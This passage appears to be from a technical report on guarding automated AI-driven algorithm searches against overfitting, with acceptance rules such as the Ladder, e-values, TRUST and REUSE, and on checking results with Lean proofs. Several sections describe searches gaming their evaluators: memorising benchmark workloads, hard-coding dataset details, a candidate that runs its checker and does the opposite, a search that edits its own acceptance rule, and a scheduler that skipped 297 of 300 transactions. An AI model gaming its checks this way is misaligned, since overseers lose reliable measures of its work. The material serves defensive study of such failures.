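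The bound no longer holds once earlier scores influence later programs. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show why with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, which show entrants their score on hidden answers. For a test with 100 hidden yes-or-no answers, it works like this:

1. Submit 200 sheets of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the sheets that got at least half the answers right.
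3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

Suppose an attacker submits random answer sheets to a leaderboard, keeps the ones that score well, and combines them by vote. The final sheet will get about 78% right, although the attacker knows nothing about the questions and would get 50% on new ones. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the vote combines this information. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can therefore grow with the square root of the number of submissions. An algorithm search does not guess at random, but it also keeps and combines what scored well, and the model's prompts include the scores.

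*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies that found less overfitting to reused benchmarks in practice than the worst-case theory allows.

### The Ladder

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's method for keeping a leaderboard accurate. It reveals a new score only when a candidate clearly beats the best one so far. In a search where higher scores are better, it works as follows:

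1. Choose a margin η, such as 5 points, and set the recorded best score R below any possible score.
2. Score the next candidate on the selection set.
3. If its score is higher than R + η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make that the new R.
4. Otherwise leave R as it is.
5. Report R to the search, and return to step 2.

If R is 70%, a candidate that scores 73% is reported as 70%, while one that scores 76.6% raises R to 75%. Small differences, which may be random, can't guide the search because they aren't reported.

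The guarantee says that after t candidates, R differs from the true score of the best candidate so far by more than ε + η with a probability of at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1)

The guarantee holds however the search picks its candidates. R can rise only about 1/η times, so there are few possible histories of feedback, and the proof adds up the risk over all of them. With the best choice of η, the error shrinks in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k candidates and n items. The number of candidates has little effect, but halving the error takes roughly eight times as many items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 with a randomised version.

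The guarantee is too weak for small benchmarks. With η = 0.07 and ε = 0.13, it takes about 5,400 items to keep R within 20 points of the truth after 1,000 candidates, at 95% confidence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when several accounts each have their own Ladder on the same items, the number of items needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to islands that each track their own best score.

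The Ladder can do better in practice than its guarantee. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested Claude-based research agents on eight datasets. On the classification tasks, the Ladder gave valid confidence ranges that were narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier ones. The same agents could overfit when they had access to the validation data. A search that uses the Ladder must therefore keep the validation items and their error messages out of its prompts.

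Operators who don't know what margin to choose can use Blum and Hardt's version that doesn't need one. It compares the candidate with the incumbent on each of the n items, calculates the standard deviation d of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than d/√n. With 256 items and d = 0.3, the candidate must improve by more than 1.9 points. Blum and Hardt describe this test as mainly a rule of thumb, because reusing the items breaks the assumptions behind it.

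A population-based search needs a score for every program so that it can choose parents, and the Ladder does not provide all of these scores. Such a search could rank its candidates on one set of items and use the Ladder on a second set to decide when to replace the current best program.

### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout also limits what each test reveals, but it lets the search use one set of items freely and guards a second. Thresholdout, the algorithm Dwork, Feldman and colleagues present in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares each candidate's average scores on the open and guarded sets. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point, it returns the open score, so the search learns only that the scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the guarded score with some random noise and deducts one from a budget.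 When the budget runs out, it stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single item can noticeably affect the answer.

If a candidate scores 84% on the open set and 83.5% on the guarded set, the search receives the answer 84%. If the guarded score were 75%, the answer might be 75.3%, and the search would use up one unit of its budget. An answer that only confirms the open score reveals very little about the guarded set, so the set can be used to check a huge number of candidates as long as few of them overfit. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) puts the limit on uses at roughly the square of the number of guarded items.

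The exact theorem requires far more guarded items than this suggests. For 1,000 candidates, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires about 1.7 million. Few algorithm searches have nearly that many. Operators with a few hundred items can still copy the design by revealing as little as possible about the guarded set, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply to them.

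### Holding out items and holding out whole tasks

A held-out set of new items from the same benchmark shows how much of a score was luck with particular items, but not whether the algorithm works on other kinds of problem. If every workload in a scheduling benchmark comes from one data centre, the held-out workloads do too, and a scheduler tuned to patterns in that centre's workloads will pass the held-out test. Checking whether the scheduler works elsewhere requires workloads from another data centre.

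*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a generator of tasks in which an agent invents machine-learning algorithms. DiscoGen separates the problems the agent can experiment on from those used to test the finished algorithm. In one example, the agent designs a neural network and a training objective for programs that play games and control robots. It can experiment with Ant, a simulated walking robot, and Freeway, a video game. DiscoGen then uses the finished algorithm to train new programs on Pusher, a robot arm, and Craftax, a survival game. It creates the code for these tests only after the search ends, so the agent cannot read it.

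A different method looked best on the hidden datasets. In one experiment, a language model revised an agent's prompt 30 times, using between 1 and 30 different tasks. Goldie and colleagues then used Elo scores, which come from head-to-head comparisons, to rate the agent's algorithms on new tasks.

| Tasks used to revise the prompt | Rating on datasets open to the agent | Rating on hidden datasets |
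|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 |

Five tasks looked best on the open datasets, but the rating on the hidden datasets rose steadily with the number of tasks. The same happened in fields of machine learning that the prompt revision had not covered. Some of the agents' programs failed outright on hidden datasets because they hard-coded details of the open ones, such as data dimensions.

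Splitting by task leaves fewer independent tests than there are items. A thousand items from two data centres can show in detail how the scheduler performs at those two, but they provide only two examples of how it performs at a new one. Operators with few tasks can hold back at least one complete benchmark. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes an automated search that did this. A candidate that failed on the held-back benchmark was rejected, and the result was never fed back into the search.

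Splitting by item can still leave the same text on both sides of the split. Hu and Tang separated their items by identification number and later found 12 TREC questions with exact copies on both sides. Removing them did not change the conclusions, but operators should compare the items' contents before the search starts.

### How many items a selection set needs

The number of items depends on the improvement the search should detect and on how often the candidate and the incumbent get different results. Items on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. If they differ on a share q of the items and the true improvement is δ, the required number is about

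n = 6.2 × (q − δ²)/δ²

With this many items, a candidate that is truly δ better than the incumbent passes the test 80% of the time, and one that is no better passes 5% of the time.

| Items with different results | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 770 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 240 | 1,500 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 490 | 3,100 | 12,400 |

Operators can estimate q before launch by running the first program and a few rewrites of it on the same items. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as running times, they can replace q − δ² with the variance of the item-by-item differences.

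The table covers one comparison on fresh items. To keep the chance of any false pass at 5% over 1,000 comparisons, the search needs about 3.6 times as many items, or roughly 870 instead of 240. Even this assumes that earlier results do not influence later candidates, but in a search they always do to some extent.

Very small held-out sets detect only large failures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), most test suites left four to eight held-out cases, so one case could change the score by 12 to 25 points. The paper's system skips the held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases. On its largest suite, scores rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases, which is some evidence that the gain was real.

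If a large selection set takes too much compute, operators can at least correct the reported gain by scoring the first program and the current incumbent on items the search has never used. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection items, making this correction with 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score candidates. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 still left the gain in many individual runs in doubt.

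## Rules for accepting a change, and the limits of any such rule

The *acceptance rule* determines whether a candidate replaces the incumbent or enters the population. Most searches use the keep-if-better rule, also called greedy acceptance. When scores depend partly on chance, this rule sometimes accepts a candidate that is equal to or worse than the incumbent.

### Greedy acceptance over many rounds

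Suppose a search scores the incumbent and each candidate on the same 40 items and accepts any candidate that scores higher. If two equally good programs get different results on 10% of items, an equally good candidate will score higher about 40% of the time, lower about 40% of the time, and tie otherwise. A search that tries 100 such candidates, with fresh items in every round, will replace its incumbent about 40 times without improving.

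*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small language models that answered maths and science questions while a separate model proposed changes to their instructions. The loop reused the same 40 items to decide which changes to accept, and a separate set of 120 items tested whether each accepted change had helped. When no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance let in 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their early runs but not in their preregistered ones, so there is better evidence that greedy acceptance lets in useless changes than that it lowers accuracy.

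### Testing until the candidate passes

A stricter rule, called the sign test or the exact McNemar test, counts only the items on which the two programs get different results. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a one-half chance of winning each of these items. It would win 9 or more out of 11 at most 3.3% of the time, so a candidate with 9 wins is accepted at the usual 5% level. Eight wins are not enough, because such a candidate could win 8 or more up to 11% of the time.

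The 5% holds for a single test on a number of items that the operators fixed in advance. Each time they run more items after an inconclusive result and test again, a useless candidate gets another chance to pass by luck. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, simulated this for a search that improves robot control programs. The simulation compared two equally good programs after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, and accepted the new one as soon as it passed. It passed in 16.1% of comparisons, over three times the nominal 5%. Twelve independent tests would have produced a false pass 46% of the time. The simulated rate is lower because each test includes all the earlier trials.

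An unattended search checks its own results every round, so it can easily end up testing in this way. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, concludes that such loops need tests that remain valid however often the results are checked.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a running measure of evidence that has this property. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the candidate. In ZayxShawn's version, the gambler stakes half of the current wealth on each item where the candidate and the incumbent differ, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the average wealth never rises above 1.

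The rule accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. For a useless candidate, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who started with 1 could stop at 20 and leave a fair game with more than 1 on average, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on when the gambler stops, so the search can check the wealth after every item.

In return for this freedom, the e-value demands more wins than a sign test of fixed size:

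| Items the candidate loses | Wins needed in a sign test at 5% | Wins needed to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |

In Yu's simulation, an e-value test accepted 0.3% of useless candidates. It detected a real 8-point improvement 61% of the time, after an average of 920 trials. A related test that spreads its bets over many possible sizes of improvement accepted 0.7% of useless candidates and detected the real improvement 86% of the time.

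These rates hold only if both programs face the same conditions. When Yu simulated conditions that affected each program separately, the false acceptance rates of all the item-by-item tests, including the e-value, rose to between 12% and 51%. In a search for faster code, this could happen if the evaluator timed the incumbent on a busy machine and the candidate on an idle one. The candidate would look faster on every item, and the evidence for it would grow quickly even if it were no faster. The evaluator should run both programs on the same inputs and the same machine, at about the same time.

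ZayxShawn tested the e-value rule, called PACE, on a loop with one large improvement hidden among many useless proposals. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which brought no improvement. PACE accepted only the real improvement, and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. When the hidden improvement was smaller, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained 18, since a strict rule also misses some real gains.

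PACE limits the chance of accepting a useless candidate on each test, but not over the whole run. If a search tests 200 useless candidates at the 5% level, it may accept up to ten of them on average. The per-test limit fails if the search scores several candidates and then tests only the best one on the same items, because that candidate's score is partly luck.

### TRUST

A rule can protect a whole run by keeping the chance of even one false acceptance small. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing a fixed amount of risk among all the decisions in a run. With many decisions, each gets so little risk that the search may reject nearly every change.

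Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected *share* of accepted changes that are bad. Their rule, TRUST, counts a change as bad if it lowers true performance by at least a tolerance ε, such as 10 points. It works as follows:

1. The operators choose an error budget q, a number of rounds T and the tolerance ε.
2. Before scoring a candidate, TRUST spends part of the remaining budget on it. By default, it divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds.
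3. It multiplies this amount by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. The result is the test level α, and the candidate needs evidence of 1/α.
4. The search runs the candidate and the incumbent on randomly drawn items and updates an e-value after each one.
5. If the evidence reaches 1/α, the candidate becomes the incumbent. If the items for that round run out first, the incumbent stays.

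With a budget of 0.1 over 20 rounds, each round gets 0.1/20 = 0.005, so the first candidate needs evidence of 1/0.005 = 200. If the search rejects it, the next candidate also needs 200, but if the search accepts it, the next candidate's test level rises to 0.01 and it needs only 100. After three acceptances the requirement is 50, and after nine it is 20.

The requirement falls because one bad change is a smaller share of a larger total. If the search has already accepted R changes, a bad change in the current round makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final total. The chance of accepting a bad candidate is at most α, so the round adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of bad changes. TRUST deducts this amount from the budget, and the deductions can never add up to more than q.

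The tolerance makes TRUST more lenient than a test for improvement. Suppose ε is 10 points and the e-value stakes half of its wealth on each fresh item. A tie then multiplies the evidence by 1.056, since ties are some evidence that the candidate isn't 10 points worse. After 98 ties in a row the evidence reaches 200, and TRUST accepts a candidate that has not won a single item. This is useful for a rewrite that gives the same results with simpler code. A sign test could never accept such a rewrite, because no number of items helps if the results never differ, as *Masked Erosion* (2026) notes for a similar test. But small losses can add up. Five accepted changes could lose 9 points each, and 45 in total, without any of them counting as bad.

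TRUST can also use a language model to assess each candidate in light of the search history, and then use more of its budget on promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if the model's assessments are poor, because TRUST sets the test level before it scores the candidate and still deducts the amount used from the budget. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues compared the two versions, the final score was 44.9% with the model's advice and 43.8% without it, a difference within the range of chance.

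### What TRUST achieved

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that edited their own instructions, memory and workflow. They used three benchmarks, two language models and five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. The error budget was 0.3 and the tolerance 10 points, so the theorem itself promised only that at most 30% of accepted changes would cost 10 points or more. The results were much better than that:

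| Rule | Average gain | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Wu and colleagues, first version | 0 | None accepted | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues, second version | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The rate that dropped from 45.59% to 2.78% counts every accepted change that failed to improve true performance, including harmless ones, so it is a stricter measure than the one in the theorem. TRUST also avoided most temporary losses. The largest fall in performance during a run averaged 5 points under greedy acceptance and 0.05 under TRUST.

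The final gains were much closer. TRUST beat greedy acceptance by 1.2 points on average but did worse in two of the six combinations. Greedy acceptance let through many useless changes, but it also accepted half of the improving ones, while TRUST accepted only one in seven of those.

### The assumption about reused items

TRUST draws its items from a fixed pool and returns them after each round, so it tests later candidates on items that have already influenced the search. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how much this reuse can inflate a bad candidate's score. With the settings in the experiments, it assumes that a candidate truly 10 or more points worse than the incumbent still scores at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused items. TRUST makes the test slightly stricter to allow for the 2-point difference.

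Gao and colleagues offer no way to measure this bias, and their results depended on how large an allowance TRUST made for it. In one setting, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement was 23% with no allowance, 10% with the standard allowance and zero with three times the standard.

An algorithm search can easily violate the assumption, for example by producing a scheduler that has memorised good schedules for the benchmark's workloads. This scheduler beats the incumbent on every reused workload, so the evidence quickly passes 200 and TRUST accepts a program that is useless on new workloads.

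*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* presents a rule called REUSE that replaces this assumption with a restriction on what the search learns. After each round, the search learns only whether REUSE accepted a candidate and which one, never the scores. It can use separate development data as freely as it likes. The guarded items can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions, so REUSE divides its error budget among all the sequences that could have occurred, much as the Ladder's proof adds up the risk over possible histories. With K candidates per round and p earlier acceptances, a comparison in round t gets this share of the total error α:

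1 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. With probability at least 1 − α, every change that REUSE accepts is a real improvement.

The required evidence grows quickly. Suppose α = 0.05, each round has one candidate, and each share is split equally between the test and estimating the size of the gain. A candidate then needs eight wins and no losses in the first round, and 29 wins and no losses in round 20 if three candidates have already been accepted.

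REUSE therefore suits searches with plenty of data. In its main experiment, a language model adjusted programs that predict forest types. The search ran for 200 rounds with up to eight candidates in each, and used 2,000 or 10,000 guarded items. None of the changes accepted under REUSE were false, compared with up to 20.7% under the other rules. Final performance under REUSE was within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

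### Cleaner decisions, similar final programs

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules over whole runs, and none of them did better. The sign test at the 5% level finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance on question sorting with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. These shortfalls were most of the available gain. Another rule, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. With 16 items, it finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance.

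The small selection sets probably explain much of that loss. With 16 items, a change needs at least five wins to pass a sign test, even with no losses, and that is a measured lead of 31 points. On question sorting, at least 75% of first rewrites improved on the crude starting instruction, so a search that rejects them misses its best chance to improve. Most later rewrites were harmful, so a strict rule made more sense by then, but there was less left to gain.

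The third rule tried to adapt its strictness to the candidates. Hu and Tang derive the threshold that is best for a single decision on fresh items, in the simple case where the candidates' measurement errors are independent:

threshold = −μ × e²/s²

μ is the average true effect of a candidate, s is how much the true effects vary, and e is the size of the measurement error. If the average candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent and both s and e are 5 points, the search should accept only measured gains of at least 5 points. If s is 2 points and the other values stay the same, the threshold rises to 31 points, because a high score is then nearly all measurement error. Greedy acceptance is best only when the average candidate is neither better nor worse than the incumbent.

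Hu and Tang estimated these quantities in trial runs and used a fuller version of the formula. With 16 items, this rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, a gap again close to what chance could produce. Greedy acceptance on reused items may already be stricter than it looks, because an incumbent that scored well by luck is hard to beat.

Hu and Tang's results are compatible with those for TRUST. TRUST had a pool of 200 items to draw on, while Hu and Tang tested the stricter rules with 16 or 64, and even TRUST's advantage in final gain was small. Yu found the same pattern with eight saved versions of a robot control program. An e-value rule made few false acceptances, but the versions it chose succeeded in 53.9% of held-out trials, compared with 54.4% for random search and 60% for taking the last version. The versions came from a single training series that kept improving, which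 is the most favorable case for taking the last version.

Strict rules therefore seem to reduce false acceptances reliably without producing much better programs. As Sengupta points out, a rule can only select among behaviours that the model already produces. None of these experiments involved a search for algorithms, so the effects of strict rules could differ there.

A search that keeps a population can use a greedy rule to admit candidates and a strict rule to replace the incumbent. Greedy admission does little lasting harm because earlier programs can remain as possible parents. A strict rule is more valuable for replacing the incumbent, particularly if operators will report the new program's gain or deploy it without reading the code.

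### Small steps that add up to nothing

Even when each accepted change looks harmless, the search may end up where it started. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) ran a loop that repaired an agent for answering questions about long chat histories. The loop used 50 questions to propose each repair and accepted it only if accuracy on 100 others did not fall.

One of the five runs accepted six changes, each of which passed this test at the time. One change raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, but later changes brought it back down, and the run ended at 79%, compared with 78% for the original agent. The final version correctly answered seven questions that the original had missed, but missed six that the original had answered correctly. Another run accepted four changes and rose from 78% to 88%, so a long series of changes isn't harmful in itself.

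The test was too weak to detect small losses. If two versions get different results on 13 of 100 questions, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. A change that lowers the true score by 1 point will pass a "no worse" test almost half the time. The loop also used the same 100 questions for every decision and compared each candidate only with the previous version.

Nakajima suggests a stricter threshold, such as a measured gain of at least 2 points. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would also help. In the run that ended at 79%, the later changes would then have been compared with the version that scored 85%.

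### A margin and a limit on complexity

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a two-condition rule guarantees a real gain at every step. The candidate must beat the incumbent by a margin, and it must belong to a family of programs whose complexity the operators limited before they saw the validation data.

The limit lets us calculate a bound ε that, with high probability, is larger than the measurement error of every program in the family. If the incumbent and the candidate are each off by at most ε, a measured gain of 2ε + τ means a true gain of at least τ. The same items can be used for any number of rounds because the bound already covers every program the search could propose. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the error rate can fall by at most 20 points and τ is 2 points, the search can accept at most ten changes.

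For code, the required number of items is usually impractically large. If programs are limited to 1,000 characters of 8 bits each, simply counting all possible programs gives a requirement of about 1.1 million items for an ε of 5 points at 95% confidence. With a limit of 100 characters, the requirement is still about 112,000 items.

The guarantee also fails if the search can edit the acceptance rule. A search that rewrites its own code could weaken the rule and then pass it, so Wang and colleagues require the rule to be fixed or protected by something outside the search.

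### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

All these rules judge programs from a limited set of tests. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no checker that always finishes can, for all programs, accept every true improvement and reject every other change.

Suppose a program should output 1, and the incumbent outputs 0. Any program that outputs 1 is then an improvement. Now consider this candidate:

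```python
def candidate():
    verdict = checker(incumbent_code, own_code())
    return 0 if verdict == "accept" else 1
```

The function `own_code` returns the candidate's source code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. The candidate runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

If the checker accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the checker should have rejected it. If the checker rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the checker should have accepted it. The argument needs a checker that always finishes, because otherwise the candidate might wait forever and output nothing.

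The example uses a simple goal, but the proof works for any goal that depends only on what a program does, as long as some behaviour is better than another. The same construction also defeats a checker with more tests or a better model of the goal, because that checker is still a program.

Moser and colleagues also consider several ways around the theorem:

- **Search for one improvement:** A search does not have to judge every candidate correctly, only to find one improvement when the list of proposals contains one. This is impossible too, because the list can contain a program that does the opposite of whatever the search decides.
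- **Random decisions:** If a checker flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, another program could simulate every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist.
- **A hidden checker:** Without the checker's code, a model can't easily write the contrary program. The program still exists, however, and a model can learn to predict the checker from its past decisions.
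- **Formal proofs:** A checker can demand a proof that each candidate is better. It then never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many true ones that have no such proof.

The theorem does not cover a checker that consults a person, since it applies only to fully automated ones.

### What bounded tests recover

A checker can be perfect if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. It runs the incumbent and each candidate for up to T steps, counts any unfinished run as a failure, and compares the scores. If the number of candidates is also limited, the checker always finishes, and it finds a candidate with a higher time-limited score whenever there is one.

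The contrary program fails under these conditions. To judge a candidate, the checker may have to run it for all T steps and then do further work, so the checker needs more than T steps. A candidate that runs the checker therefore exceeds the limit and scores zero.

But the checker is perfect only for the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one. For example, suppose the first program solves all ten tasks but always runs slightly over the time limit. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and gives a wrong answer on another.

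| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The checker accepts all five changes, and its verdict on the bounded score is correct each time. No program refers to itself or tampers with the evaluator, and none of the results are due to chance. A stricter statistical test would not help, because the score is exact but measures the wrong quantity.

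### How far this applies to benchmark searches

Ordinary algorithm searches have time limits and finite budgets, so the impossibility theorem doesn't prevent them from comparing benchmark scores correctly. The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that every unrestricted checker fails on some program, not that a search is likely to produce one. The contrary program has to run the checker, which is even harder when the search isolates its candidates from the evaluator.

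The series of falling true scores is closer to what can happen in practice, but this depends on the goal. If the operators want one good packing of 26 circles, an exact check of the positions tests the whole goal, so there is no hidden loss. If answers that arrive after the time limit are useless, the bounded score in the table is the true score, and all five changes are real improvements.

An acceptance rule can let in harmful changes when the finished algorithm will get more time or larger problems than the evaluator allows. Suppose a search for a 3-SAT solver gives each candidate 60 seconds per problem, but users will let the solver run for an hour. The search may accept changes that speed up easy problems but leave the solver unable to finish hard ones, because the evaluator already counts any problem that takes more than 60 seconds as a failure.

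Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally rerunning the program with a longer one. In the table, a test with twice the time would show the loss as soon as version 1 was compared with version 0. It is still an open question how fast such losses can grow when the search adapts to the schedule of the longer tests, so operators should keep that schedule and the results out of the model's prompts.

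## Checking the final algorithm after the search ends

The winner of a search has passed every check in the loop, but it was also selected using those checks, so passing them is weaker evidence than it would be for a program picked at random. Suppose 1% of candidates have a flaw that raises their score and that every check misses. Because the search favors high scores, the chance that the winner has such a flaw can be far above 1%. Even without one, the winner's score is probably too high because of the winner's curse. The operators therefore need checks that were not used in the search. The table ranks five of them by how much a pass rules out.

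| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The stated property holds for every input | Whether the statement matches the intended goal, and often the speed in practice |
| Exact check of an output | This output is valid and has the reported score | How the program does on other inputs |
| Rerun by another team | The result does not depend on one machine, dataset or lucky run | Mistakes in the task definition that both teams used |
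| Test set opened once | A fair estimate of performance on similar items | Performance on other kinds of items |
| A person reading the code | How the program works and which inputs might break it | Whatever the reader overlooks |

A proof is the strongest check, but it is not always possible. For example, no proof can show that a scheduler will suit next month's workloads, so the best evidence may be its performance on recent workloads kept hidden from the search.

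### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of it, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

The check also works for proofs too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checker's kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

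A month earlier, OpenAI had published an AI-discovered algorithm with a Lean proof that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time on the hardest problems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm counts a formula's solutions exactly, in subexponential time and with polynomial memory. No benchmark could have established this, because the claim covers formulas of every size. Zhang and colleagues extrapolated the running times of their 3-SAT solvers from small problems, so they could only estimate how those times grow.

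Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the accompanying paper, but one that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Lean has not checked the paper's argument for the stronger bound.

Neither bound shows that the algorithm is fast in practice. "Subexponential" describes only how the running time grows as problems get very large. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that needs 2^(100n/log₂ n) steps for n variables is subexponential, but it beats trying all 2ⁿ combinations only when log₂ n exceeds 100, or more than 10³⁰ variables. At 1,000 variables it would need about 2^10,000 steps, compared with 2^1,000 for trying everything. Operators who want a fast solver still have to time it on the problems they care about.

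Specialists also have work to do after the kernel finishes. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked OpenAI for all the raw data and warned against treating their involvement as a certification. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

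### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Suppose a search for a sorting algorithm returns this program, together with a proof that its output is always in order:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem output_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  unfold mySort
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

The sorting program returns an empty list for every input. Lean still accepts the proof that the output is in order, because an empty list is always in order. The theorem leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, `(mySort xs).Perm xs`. The transaction evaluator had a similar gap, which let a scheduler skip 297 of its 300 transactions.

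noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two further gaps. A proof can assume extra axioms, and the keyword `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without a proof. Both are easy to find, because the command `#print axioms` reveals them. A wrong statement produces no such warning, so a person has to compare it with the intended goal.

A committee of five physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes several of the fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. The written proof has 1,147 pages, and its Lean formalisation has about a million lines. The committee checked that the formalisation matched the problem and accepted the result, but said it did not claim to fully understand the written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

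This did not end the argument about what OpenAI had proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the theorem establishes only a weak form of existence. The official prize problem does not accept this form unless the solver also proves further properties. Rerunning the kernel cannot settle the dispute, because both sides can accept the proof and still disagree about whether it solves the prize problem.

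A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it is supposed to confirm. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which confirms the theorem but not the original argument.

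Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and therefore proves less. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's reasoning, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

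After an algorithm search, operators need to watch for differences between the program they proved correct and the program they run. If they prove a sorting routine correct in Lean and then deploy a faster C++ version, the proof doesn't cover mistakes in the translation. A proof about exact real numbers likewise doesn't cover rounding errors in the deployed code. Operators can avoid the problem by running the verified code. Otherwise, they should at least compare the two versions on many inputs.

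### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

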